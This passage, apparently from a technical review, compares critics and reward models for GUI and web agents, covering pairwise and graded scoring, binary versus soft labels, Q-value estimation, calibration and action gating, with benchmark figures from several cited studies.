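A program can compute these grades by measuring distance, but no similar formula measures progress towards a goal. On the sweater page, the distance between "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" doesn't determine how useful "Add to Cart" is.

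### Beating one rival and beating four

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents WebPRMBench, a common test in which critics for websites compare actions directly. It was built from four web environments and has 1,150 pages, each with one preferred action and four rejected ones, which gives 4,600 pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the critic prefers the right action. Best-of-N accuracy is stricter because the preferred action must beat all four others on its page.

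Zhang and colleagues argue that critics which output a single number reduce progress to a coarse signal with little grounding in the page. Their own critic, WebArbiter, receives two actions and writes a justification based on principles that it states for the current task, then a verdict on which action is better. It first learns from 9,642 examples of such reasoning, then from 18,921 pairs through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts.

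The table shows average scores reported in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026). Web-Shepherd is an earlier critic that checks each action against a list of subgoals. "Direct verdict" is a critic built on the same model as WebArbiter-7B and trained to name the better action without reasoning.

| Critic | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.64% | 56.92% |
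| GPT-5 | 82.13% | 65.50% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 64.34% | 43.28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critic training | 77.61% | 42.78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct verdict | 82.02% | 55.80% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.19% | 74.60% |

GPT-4o mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5 on pairs, but its rate of ranking the correct action above all four rivals is almost 9 points lower. The difference comes from how the mistakes are spread, since four mistakes on one page lead to only one wrong choice, but the same number spread over four pages can lead to four. If a critic with GPT-5's pairwise accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would get all four comparisons right on only about 46 percent of pages. GPT-5 does so on 65.5 percent because its mistakes cluster on certain pages.

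Single scores are more attractive than pairwise accuracy suggests. A critic that scores actions at random gets 50 percent of pairs right and picks the best of five actions 20 percent of the time. A critic that flips a coin for every comparison also gets 50 percent of pairs right, but the best action wins all four of its comparisons only 6 percent of the time. The coin-flipping critic would do better in a real tournament, because the best action can win without facing every other action.

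Web-Shepherd's low average is weak evidence against scoring actions separately. Its best-of-N accuracy is 73.69 percent on Mind2Web but between 25 and 44 percent in the other three environments, so its main weakness seems to be generalizing to different websites. It also differs from WebArbiter in its training and its use of checklists.

WebArbiter and the direct-verdict critic both compare pairs and start from Qwen2.5-7B, but WebArbiter is almost 19 points better at picking the best action. Its reasoning and reinforcement learning evidently help a lot. In *GUI-Shepherd*, a critic that learned to write out reasons did no better than a direct one, but the reasoning critic had only supervised training.

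### Comparing where the actions lead

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* describes a way to find out, without running new tests, where the alternatives to a recorded action lead. Recorded runs sometimes pass through the same web page and then take different actions. The method merges these matching pages into a graph that shows where each of those actions leads. Applied to 2,839 runs, it produced 7,730 pages with more than one known continuation.

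The method uses these pages to train a world model that writes a short description of the page an action will lead to. A second language model reads the description and two real pages, one reached by that action and one by a different action, and picks the page that fits. The world model gets a reward when the pick is right, so it learns to describe what sets an action's result apart. For "Add to Cart", that would be the new item in the cart rather than the sweater photographs, which were there before.

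When the world model was trained with this objective, the second model identified the right page 80.80 percent of the time. When the same world model was instead trained on the same data to reproduce the full structure of the next page, the figure was 47.77 percent, about the same as guessing.

The descriptions also helped critics choose. In the next table, all three critics use Qwen2.5-7B, train on the same preferences and give a direct verdict. WebWorld-8B is an earlier world model that predicts the structure of the page.

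| Information about the next page | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.02% | 55.80% |
| Predictions by WebWorld-8B | 85.48% | 67.63% |
| Discriminative descriptions | 89.36% | 72.70% |

Giving the critic better information about the consequences of actions, without changing how it compares them, raised best-of-N accuracy by 17 points. The result is within 2 points of WebArbiter's, although the critic writes no reasoning. The information helps less when the critic has no training of its own, raising accuracy from 42.78 to 54.65 percent.

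On WebArena-Lite, a live test with 165 web tasks, GPT-4o completed 23 tasks when it proposed one action per step. When it proposed five and chose among them itself, it completed 36. When it also had descriptions of where each action would lead, it completed 47. Separating suboptimal actions from distractors probably depends on this kind of information about outcomes. We can't confirm this with WebPRMBench, because it labels the other four actions on a page only as rejected.

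### Ranking losses in mathematics

Research on mathematical reasoning compares BCE and ranking losses more directly. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) object, much as Sun and colleagues do, that BCE evaluates each step independently. Their alternative, PQM, ranks the steps of a solution by Q-value, the log-odds of reaching the right answer from that point.

PQM needs no graded labels. Li and Li derive an order from labels that only mark steps as correct or wrong. If the first three steps of a six-step solution are correct and the last three are wrong, the order is

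$$Q_6 < Q_5 < Q_4 \ll Q_0 < Q_1 < Q_2 < Q_3,$$

where $Q_0$ is the value before the first step. Each correct step removes one opportunity to go wrong. Suppose that after step 2 the next step is correct 90 percent of the time, and that the chance of a right answer is 80 percent after a correct step 3 and 10 percent after a wrong one. The chance after step 2 is then $0.9 \cdot 0.8 + 0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 73$ percent, which is lower than the 80 percent after a correct step 3. For wrong steps the argument runs in reverse, because each further wrong step removes an opportunity to recover.

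The derivation assumes that a correct step usually leads to another correct one and that a right answer is easier to reach from a correct state than from a wrong one. Li and Li also prove that, under certain conditions, the usual classification approach is a special case of their framework.

In the main example, PQM chose among Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions to MATH500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 39.8 to 51.4 percent. But PQM ranks successive steps of one solution, whereas a GUI critic has to rank alternative actions for the same step. Knowing that the third correct click is worth more than the second doesn't help a critic choose between "Buy Now" and "Add to Cart".

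A later comparison found a smaller and less consistent benefit. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) trained process reward models with BCE and with PQM's loss on the same labels, and also tried PQM's loss with a continuous score for each step as the label. ProcessBench and PRMBench test how well a model finds errors in the steps of a solution, while MATH500 measures final answers.

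| Loss | Labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCE | Standard | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| PQM | Standard | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| PQM | Continuous | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2 |

With the standard labels, the ranking loss was clearly better at finding errors but slightly worse on MATH500, by seven problems out of 500. On PRMBench, changing the labels had a larger effect (11 points) than changing the loss (7 points). *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* also attributes its improvements mainly to the labels rather than a particular loss.

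## Do critics that predict a level, progress or value choose better?

There is little direct evidence that critics with numeric targets choose better than binary critics. They have helped GUI and web agents, but few studies compare them with a binary critic trained on the same data, and most use the scores to train the agent rather than to choose among its proposed actions. In mathematics, graded labels have sometimes done worse than binary ones.

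### Three numbers for one action

A quality level comes from a rubric, which describes in words what each level means. The four grades become levels if one numbers them from 3 for optimal down to 0 for unrelated. Progress is the share of the task that is complete after the action. The third target is expected future success, or the Q-value. If the agent takes action $a$ on screen $s$ and then continues as usual,

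$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is one point for completing the task and $\gamma = 1$, the Q-value is the probability that the agent will complete it.

Critics that predict a level, progress or value can each choose a different action on the same screen. Suppose the instruction is "Buy a solid black sweater in size M", and the cart already contains the right sweater in size L. People usually do this task in four main steps: find the sweater, add it to the cart, check out and pay. The numbers below are invented.

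| Candidate | Level | Progress afterwards | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap the sweater to change its size | 3 | 50% | 55% |
| Delete the sweater and start again | 2 | 0% | 70% |
| Tap "Checkout" | 1 | 75% | 5% |

Changing the size is the most efficient route, but opening the size menu makes no visible progress. This agent often taps the wrong entry in small menus, so it is more likely to succeed by starting again. Checking out looks like progress because it is the third of the four usual steps, but it leads to the wrong purchase.

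Discounting can change which action scores higher. If success comes three steps later on the first route and eight steps later on the second, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives Q-values of $0.55 \cdot 0.9^3 = 0.40$ and $0.70 \cdot 0.9^8 = 0.30$, so changing the size is now the better choice.

The Q-value is closest to what best-of-N needs because it measures whether this agent will finish the task, but it changes whenever the agent changes. A level doesn't depend on the agent's skill. Progress is easier to observe than a level or a Q-value, but it can undervalue detours.

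### Five critics and their targets

*ProgRM* (2025) trains a model to predict progress on phone tasks, and *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains one to predict Q-values. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) presents the checklist critic that WebArbiter outperformed on WebPRMBench. Two newer systems sort the steps of a finished run into levels. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this, while *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prompts an existing one.

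| Critic | Source of the target | Loss | Scores actions before execution? | Binary baseline on the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProgRM* | Steps that successful runs share, or a benchmark's milestones | BCE with fractional targets | No | Yes, trained on the success of whole runs |
| Digi-Q (Bai and colleagues) | Success verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro | Squared error | Yes | No |
| Web-Shepherd (Kim and colleagues) | Checklists that GPT-4o wrote, partly from human recordings | Next-word prediction | Yes | No, but a Bradley-Terry critic |
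| SeekJudge (Wan and colleagues) | Labels from larger models | Next-word prediction | No | The same judge, reduced to yes or no |
| Adaptive-Group Process Rewards (Shang and colleagues) | Labels from a prompted model | None | No | No |

Only Web-Shepherd chooses among an agent's candidates while the agent is at work.

### Progress as a fraction

A critic can learn to predict progress with BCE, the loss that Sun and colleagues blame for flattening the grades. *ProgRM* does this by replacing the usual label of 0 or 1 with a fraction. If the fraction is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the critic predicts 0.5.

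A program gets the fractions by comparing successful runs of the same task and extracting the steps they share, in order, as a "recipe". In a recipe of four steps, the first brings progress to 25 percent, the second to 50 percent and so on. Any step outside the recipe gets the same value as the last recipe step before it. A failed run that completes three of the four steps therefore gets 75 percent credit.

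This method credits some detours but not others. If every successful run has to scroll down to find the size menu, scrolling becomes part of the recipe and counts as progress. Most runs don't include correcting a wrong size, so that step gets no credit.

The model reads the past actions and the current screen, so it can score a candidate only after the device has executed it. *ProgRM* uses the model to train agents by rewarding each gain in progress. Reinforcement learning can credit a useful detour for later gains, but best-of-N has to choose before those gains appear.

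The binary baseline is a second model trained on the same 10,438 runs in the WikiHow app, labeled only by whether each run succeeded. The table shows how many of 150 test tasks the resulting agents completed.

| Reward used to train the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None, only imitation of successful runs | 84 |
| Binary model of success | 88 |
| Progress, from shared steps | 89 |
| Progress, from the benchmark's milestones | 93 |

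The agent completed one more task with the fully automatic progress labels than with the binary model. It completed five more with the benchmark's own milestones, but most apps don't have these, and a difference of five tasks could easily be due to chance.

*ProgRM* also reports that the two progress models recognized successful runs with 91 and 94 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the binary model. However, each model seems to have been tested on runs by the agent trained with it, so the three tests apparently used different runs. The share of successful runs in each test exactly matches the corresponding agent's success rate.

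### Values for actions that the agent never took

Digi-Q's critic can score an action before it is executed. It was trained on about 2,300 recorded runs on Android phones, with Gemini 1.5 Pro labeling whether the task was complete at each step.

The simplest target for a Q-value is the result of the run in which the action occurred, known as a Monte Carlo estimate. If the agent correctly changes the sweater's size but later enters the wrong address, the size change gets a target of zero. Bai and colleagues instead use temporal-difference learning, which minimizes

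$$\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\right)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next screen and $V(s')$ is the critic's estimate of how well the agent will do from that screen. If the agent usually succeeds once the cart has the right size, the size change gets a high target even though this run failed.

On shopping tasks, the agent trained with this critic succeeded 58.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent with Monte Carlo targets and 25.0 percent for the agent that produced the recordings. Monte Carlo targets come from the success or failure of single runs, so they are the closest thing to a binary baseline in these experiments. The result favors a better estimate of future success over a raw outcome, but a critic trained on whether each action was correct might have done better than either.

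During training, the critic ranks 16 candidate actions for each recorded screen by Q-value, and the agent learns to imitate the best one if that action's Q-value is above the average for that screen. Success rose steadily as the number of candidates increased from 1 to 16. Once trained, the agent acts without the critic.

A critic can predict success well and still be useless for choosing between actions. When Bai and colleagues built their critic on features from older image and text models, its scores hardly depended on the action. The scores mostly reflected how promising the screen was, and all the candidates for a step share the same screen. With features from an off-the-shelf vision-language model, the scores varied with the action, but not reliably with small differences such as where to click.

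To fix this, they first trained the vision-language model with BCE to predict whether an action would noticeably change the screen, and then had it learn Q-values. The agent reached 58.0 percent with this first step and 31.9 percent without it. Yes-or-no labels therefore helped this graded critic tell actions apart.

### A finer score from the same words

A critic that emits words can also give a graded score. Suppose it rates actions from 1 to 5 and gives each rating $k$ the probability $P(k)$. Instead of taking the most probable rating, a system can compute the expected rating:

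$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k).$$

| Action | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most probable rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | $0.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.3$ |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | $1.2 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.7$ |

The emitted ratings are tied, while the expected ratings put A ahead.

If a developer can't access the probabilities, the critic can judge each action several times and average the ratings for a noisy estimate of the same number. With one random judgment per action, A and B tie 33 percent of the time and B wins 11 percent of the time. With five judgments each, those figures fall to 7 and 4 percent.

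Judging an action several times also helps when a critic writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Once the reasoning concludes that the action is a mistake, the verdict is nearly certain, so its probability reflects little of the critic's uncertainty. Another attempt at the reasoning may reach a different conclusion.

Web-Shepherd combines both methods. It first writes a checklist for the task, such as finding the sweater, putting the right size in the cart and paying. For each candidate action, it writes feedback and then marks every item "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The score is

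$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of items. An item with probabilities of 0.3 for "Yes", 0.5 for "In Progress" and 0.2 for "No" contributes 0.55. The critic repeats this five times, and the system averages the results.

Kim and colleagues tested the critic on WebArena-Lite, where it chose among five proposals at each step. GPT-4o-mini completed 39 of the 165 tasks alone and 57 with the larger version of the critic. GPT-4o completed 52 alone and 65 with the critic. When GPT-4o-mini acted as its own critic, with a checklist but no training, it completed 40.

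The gain from the trained critic is substantial, but it could come from the checklists, the written feedback or the training data as much as from the finer score. Kim and colleagues didn't train a critic that only answers "correct" or "wrong", which would have helped separate these effects. The smaller version lost accuracy when they removed either the checklist or the feedback. It did better than a Bradley-Terry critic trained on the same data, especially on unfamiliar websites.

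In a common error, similar to the sweater example, the critic gave scrolling a low score when the next part of the page contained the information the agent needed.

### Do more levels help a judge?

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of levels without changing the model. They asked general models to rate each of five actions either from 1 to 5 or as "helpful", "neutral" or "not helpful", and averaged five judgments. They write that the five-point scale "consistently outperforms" the three labels, but their results are more mixed.

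GPT-4o gave the right action the highest score in 26 to 38 percent of steps across four test sets when it used five levels, compared with 12 to 20 percent when it used three labels. Guessing would give 20 percent, so ties between actions probably hurt the three-label scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better with five levels on two test sets and worse on the other two. The three-label results for GPT-4o-mini are identical to another row in the paper, which suggests a copying error.

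In another test, GPT-4o-mini marked checklist items with and without the option "In Progress". Adding this middle level raised the share of steps on which it chose the right action from 33.5 to 40.7 percent. This is probably the cleanest evidence that an extra level can help a critic choose, although it comes from one model not trained as a critic.

Averaging levels also requires deciding how far apart they are. Suppose a critic gives "Buy Now" a 60 percent chance of being optimal and a 40 percent chance of being an unrelated error, and gives "Add to Cart" a 100 percent chance of being suboptimal. If the levels are scored 3, 2, 1 and 0, "Buy Now" has an expected score of 1.8 and "Add to Cart" has 2.0, so the system clicks "Add to Cart". With the values 7, 3, 1 and 0 that BBBench uses for NDCG, the scores are 4.2 and 3.0, so it clicks "Buy Now". The critic's probabilities are the same in both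 cases, so the developer has to decide how much risk a shorter route is worth.

### When graded labels do worse

In mathematics, developers often label a step the way UI-Genie does, by having a model try several times to finish the problem from that step. *Athena* (2025), which trains a process reward model for problems with text and images, distinguishes hard labels from soft labels. A hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds, while a soft label is the share of attempts that succeed. If three of eight attempts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

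*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) directly compares hard (binary) and soft (graded) labels, using eight attempts per step. With 3 million training examples, the two gave similar results. After a consensus filter halved the data to 1.5 million examples, hard labels were substantially better. The paper's explanation is that noise had hidden the difference before filtering.

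Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the chance of success after a step. If the true chance is 60 percent after one step and 50 percent after another, estimates from eight attempts each would rank the two steps in the wrong order 25 percent of the time and tie them 18 percent of the time. Grades based on UI-Genie's five attempts would be even noisier.

But random noise alone can't explain why hard labels won, because soft labels are right on average and BCE learns that average given enough examples. A more likely reason is that soft labels measure how often the model succeeds after a step, not whether the step is correct. A correct step in a difficult problem may lead to success in only one of eight attempts, while a wrong step in an easy problem may lead to success in five because the model notices the mistake. The soft labels are then 0.125 and 0.625, which rank the wrong step higher.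 Both hard labels are 1, which is incorrect for the wrong step, but a good filter can remove that example. The correct step keeps its hard label of 1, while its soft label stays at 0.125.

The difficulty of the remaining task matters less when a critic compares actions on one screen, because it affects all the candidates and much of it cancels out in the ranking. The advantage of hard labels in mathematics may therefore not carry over to best-of-N for GUI agents, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

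Hard labels also have a weakness, because they depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34 percent with eight attempts and 96 percent with 64. *Athena* notes that the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model also affect the labels. It keeps only labels on which a weak and a strong model agree, which improved label quality significantly. It prefers hard labels because they work with the standard loss for language models.

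*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) takes the opposite view and trains a mathematics critic with BCE on soft labels. It argues that labels near 0.5 preserve uncertainty and have a weaker effect on training. This is only partly true, because the gradient is the difference between the critic's output and the label. A label of 0.5 gives no gradient when the output is 0.5, but a large one when the output is 0.95. A soft label also can't distinguish a step that reliably leads to success half the time from one that the developers have barely tested.

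### Grading a step after the run

SeekJudge and Adaptive-Group Process Rewards grade the steps of a finished run, so they do not have to predict what an action will do. A judge can see from the later screens that tapping the sweater opened the size menu and that the agent then chose M. Neither system can pick the next action, but both can supply rewards for training an agent, and their grades could also serve as labels for a critic that scores actions before they are executed.

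SeekJudge sorts steps into nine classes with fixed scores. Completing a subgoal scores 0.15, reversing an earlier mistake scores 0.05, and an ordinary step on the right path scores 0. A detour scores -0.05 and a harmful wrong action scores -0.15. The system also scores the whole run and adds twice the average step score to that result.

Wan and colleagues tested whether finer rewards help by training the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B to edit presentations, using the same judge in three ways. They also trained it with the benchmark's own yes-or-no check.

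| Reward | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's check, yes or no | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score for the run | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score plus average step score | 38.8% |

Replacing the run's yes-or-no score with a continuous one lowered the result by 2 points. Adding step scores then raised it by 5, to 3 points above the yes-or-no version. Repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The 2-point drop could easily be chance, and the 3-point gain is only about one standard deviation.

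Wan and colleagues also tested using each step's score to reward that step individually. Across six combinations of agent and application, success changed by anywhere from -10 to +10 points, with no consistent benefit.

Shang and colleagues divide a run into groups of steps that serve the same subgoal. A general model, Qwen3.6-27B, then labels how well the agent executed each action and what it contributed. The six contribution labels include "Useful-efficient" and "Useful-inefficient", which resemble optimal and suboptimal, as well as "Exploratory", which could cover a detour. A table converts the labels into an action score $r_{\text{act}}$ between 0 and 1, and the group gets a score $r_{\text{group}}$ in the same way. The final reward is

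$$r = r_{\text{act}}\,(0.1 + 0.9\,r_{\text{group}}).$$

A good action with a score of 0.8 in a group that scores 0.5 therefore earns 0.44.

On a test with human labels for good and bad steps, the method was right 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 and 70.8 percent for the same model with two simpler prompts. Much of the improvement comes from looking at the right part of the run, since accuracy fell to 75.4 percent when the model treated the whole run as one group. These tests convert every score to yes or no, so they don't measure whether the levels are in the right order.

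Shang and colleagues also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with these rewards and tested it on 140 desktop tasks, 65 of which it hadn't seen in training. It completed an average of 34.5 percent of the tasks over three evaluations, compared with 31.4 percent when SeekJudge supplied the step rewards and 30.4 percent when training used only the outcome of each run. The results varied by 5 to 6 points between evaluations, so the 4-point gain over outcome-only training is weak evidence that step grades help.

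Mistakes are hard to find even when the later screens are available. On a test with 5,634 labeled steps, SeekJudge found a third of the steps that people had marked as errors. Shang and colleagues' method found 57 percent of them, but more than two thirds of the steps it flagged as errors were correct.

### What grades cost, and whether people agree on them

Estimating Q-values by repeated attempts takes many actions on a phone. If each attempt takes eight more steps, making eight attempts for each of eight candidates requires 512 actions to label a single screen. The emulator also has to return to that screen 64 times, and *ProgRM* points out that many GUI environments don't support this. Its shared-step labels take far less work to produce, but they are less accurate. The model trained on them misjudged progress at key steps by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the model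 trained on the benchmark's milestones.

Human labels take preparation and checking. Kim and colleagues gave their annotators three hours of training, had ten people review the recordings and discarded 15 percent of the data. Wan and colleagues used detailed human grades for only about 20 runs to refine the instructions for larger models. Those models then labeled runs on 10,905 tasks, so any systematic error in applying the rubric could have affected the whole dataset.

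People don't always agree even on a yes-or-no question. An independent expert who judged whether 278 deliberately difficult runs had succeeded matched the final labels 80.9 percent of the time. People would probably agree less often when sorting steps into nine classes.

High agreement on a graded scale can also be misleading when most items get the same grade. Two annotators rated how well Shang and colleagues had grouped the steps, on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly every rating was a 5, so although the annotators differed by only 0.08 to 0.10 points on average, someone who gave every group a 5 without looking would have come just as close. Overall agreement on BBBench's four grades could hide disagreement in the same way. Only 3.6 percent of its actions are suboptimal, so annotators could disagree about every one of them and still agree on 96 percent of all actions.

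## When is a yes-or-no judgment the better tool?

A yes-or-no judgment can be the better tool when a system must decide whether to execute any of the candidate actions. Choosing the best candidate only requires ranking them, but this decision also requires a standard that stays the same from screen to screen. Training on "correct" and "wrong" labels can supply that standard.

Agents seem to be worse at holding back than at acting. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) introduces RealMobile, a test of 100 tasks on physical phones. In 16 of them, the agent has to refuse a costly or irreversible step, such as deleting a Weibo account, or notice that a request is impossible, such as a cycling route from Beijing to New York. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer overall, passed 10 of these 16 tasks and 75 of the other 84.

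### Four candidates, none of them right

Suppose the instruction is "Buy a solid black sweater", but the agent has opened the page of a striped one. It should go back, but none of the four actions it proposes below does that. Best-of-N still executes "Buy Now" because it always picks the highest-ranked candidate.

The table gives made-up probabilities that each action advances the task. On the striped page, the critic is fairly sure the sweater is the wrong one, so each probability is a tenth of what it would be on the right page. The last column shows each probability divided by the sum for its page, which is the ideal output of a softmax over the four candidates.

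| Candidate | Black sweater | Striped sweater | Softmax share on either page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Buy Now" | 90% | 9% | 49% |
| Click "Add to Cart" | 80% | 8% | 43% |
| Click the cart icon | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Enlarge the photo | 5% | 0.5% | 3% |

A system that accepts any action with at least a 50 percent chance would accept two actions on the first page and none on the second. The softmax shares can't support such a rule because they are the same on both pages.

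The scores behind the shares can't be reliably judged against a fixed threshold either. As with InfoNCE and the Bradley-Terry loss, adding the same amount to every score on a page leaves the loss unchanged. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shows that most effective ranking losses have this property. A critic could therefore score "Buy Now" at 3 on the black sweater's page and 7 on the striped one's without increasing its loss. A threshold of 5 would then block the right purchase and allow the wrong one.

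A critic trained with a listwise softmax loss learns nothing from pages where no candidate is right. *RD-Suite* (2023) writes this loss as $-\sum_i y_i \log P_i$, where $y_i$ is candidate $i$'s label and $P_i$ is its softmax share. If every label is 0, the loss is 0 whatever the scores are. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) would push every score down.

### What a threshold needs

A critic is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the actions are correct. If it gives each of 100 actions an 80 percent chance of being correct, about 80 of them should be. An ideal critic trained with binary cross-entropy (BCE) is calibrated with respect to the labels it learned from.

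A calibrated probability lets a developer set a different threshold for each kind of action. Suppose the system can ask the user at a cost of $c$, while a wrong action costs $C$ and $p$ is the chance that the action is right. Executing is better on average when $(1-p)\,C < c$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{C}.$$

If a wrong tap is twice as bad as asking the user a question, the agent should tap only when the probability that the tap is correct is above 50 percent. If a wrong payment is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 95 percent. These thresholds can't be applied to a critic that outputs only "correct" or "wrong", so the better tool here is a critic that is trained on binary labels but outputs a probability.

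BCE doesn't guarantee calibration in use, though. GAIA's training data are about half right and half wrong. If an agent is right four times out of five, and its right and wrong actions otherwise look like those in training, the odds of "correct" are four times as high as in an even split, so a score of 50 percent should be 80 percent. Labels made by matching actions to a recording add further error, because they measure agreement with the recording rather than correctness.

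When a general model is used as a critic, the prompt can shift its threshold for accepting a step. Shang and colleagues list results for GPT-5 judging steps of finished desktop runs with two different prompts. With one prompt, it accepted 92 percent of the good steps and 38 percent of the bad ones. With the other, it accepted 65 percent of the good steps and 14 percent of the bad ones. Overall accuracy was similar, at 78 and 75 percent.

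Online ranking systems often need both an order and a usable probability, such as the chance of a click. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) compares losses on both. Of the single losses, the pointwise loss was the best calibrated but produced worse rankings than a pairwise and a listwise loss, both of which were "completely uncalibrated". This result supports part of Sun and colleagues' case against BCE, although it comes from a different field.

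Adding the two losses together fixes the level of the scores, but the losses conflict because different scores minimize each one. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) removes the conflict by applying the listwise loss to the probabilities from BCE, so that the same scores minimize both losses. *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (2022) gives the model two outputs per item, one for "click" and one for "no click". The difference between them gives the probability, while the ranking loss compares each output across items. A GUI critic already has two such outputs, its logits for "correct" and "wrong", so a developer could try the same method.

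*Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) mentions in its overview another method, which adds a virtual candidate to each list. If this candidate always has a score of 0 and stands for "none of these", the share of a real candidate becomes $e^{s_i}/(1+\sum_j e^{s_j})$, which does change when all the scores rise. With one real candidate, this is the sigmoid that BCE uses. However, in the comparison of losses above, this method had the worst calibration of the three combined methods from one earlier study.

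### Gates on live devices

Wu and colleagues used OS-Oracle to accept or reject the actions proposed by the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with up to three attempts per step. Success on OSWorld rose from 29.2 to 31.0 percent, a gain of about seven of the benchmark's 369 tasks.

A difference of that size could be chance. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations of up to 4 points across repeated runs of the same system on 360 of these tasks.

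The gain is also much smaller than the critic's error rates would suggest. If an agent were right 70 percent of the time and its attempts were independent, a gate with OS-Oracle's acceptance rates on OS-Critic Bench (86 percent of right actions, 50 percent of wrong ones) would raise its accuracy to 79 percent per step. A likely reason, as with GAIA's live gains, is that further attempts at a hard step rarely include a right action.

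A gate can also do harm by rejecting correct actions, and this risk grows as the agent improves. The table shows what share of the actions each critic rejects would be wrong for agents of different ability, assuming the critic keeps its error rates from OS-Critic Bench. HiViG is Lee and colleagues' system.

| Critic | Agent right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 48% | 19% |
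| OS-Oracle | 78% | 60% | 28% |
| HiViG | 90% | 79% | 49% |

If an agent is right nine times out of ten, more than two thirds of the actions OS-Oracle rejects would be correct. Rejecting a correct action isn't always harmful, since the agent may propose it again, but it can also lead the agent away from completing the task.

HiViG's critic does better in this table because it rarely rejects an action. Lee and colleagues report that it rejected 1.9 percent of correct actions, and that 89.7 percent of the actions it rejected were wrong. These figures imply that it caught only about 17 percent of the wrong actions. Although its benchmark accuracy was 59.3 percent, 9 points below OS-Oracle's, it may well be the safer gate for a strong agent.

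### A verdict with an explanation

HiViG's critic checks where a click would land instead of relying on the agent's description of it. An agent may write "Click on the Sales menu" but give the coordinates of the Catalog icon next to it. HiViG draws a red X on the screenshot at the click's coordinates, and the critic has to identify what is under it. In training, Lee and colleagues hid the agent's description in 30 percent of the examples so that the critic would learn to use the screenshot.

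The critic then predicts what the action will do and grades it "Good" or "Bad". For a bad action, the critic also names the type of error and explains the error, and the agent gets one chance to revise. The critic also keeps a short summary of what the agent has achieved so far.

The next table shows task success in percent, averaged over a web, a phone and a desktop benchmark. In the two best-of-two versions, an untrained model scored two candidates and the system executed the higher-scoring one.

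| Help for the agent | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 41.4 |
| Best of two, first scoring prompt | 32.4 | 41.0 |
| Best of two, second scoring prompt | 29.7 | 40.9 |
| GUI-Critic-R1, with feedback | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| HiViG | 38.3 | 50.4 |

HiViG helped both agents, while GUI-Critic-R1 slightly helped the weaker one and clearly hurt the stronger one, as one would expect if GUI-Critic-R1 wrongly rejected many actions.

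The comparison with the best-of-two versions favors HiViG as a system but doesn't show that verdicts work better than scores. Lee and colleagues take the failure of those versions as evidence of a fundamental limit of numerical scores. But the versions had only two candidates to choose from, and their scoring model had no training as a critic, while HiViG's critic was trained on 52,000 examples.

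Much of the benefit also comes from the summary. On the 154 web tasks, Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| Version | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 13.5% | 30.0% |
| Action check only | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summary only | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

By itself, the check helped the first agent complete about 12 more tasks and the second about 8 more. It added only three or four for agents that already had the summary. The red X seems to help the check, because the success rate with Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 25.3 to 20.8 percent when Lee and colleagues trained the critic without the red X. The full system roughly doubled the time per step on the web tasks, from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

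### Cleaning training data

A developer who collects an agent's runs as training data has to decide which steps to keep. This yes-or-no decision covers steps from many screens, so it needs a common standard rather than a ranking within each screen.

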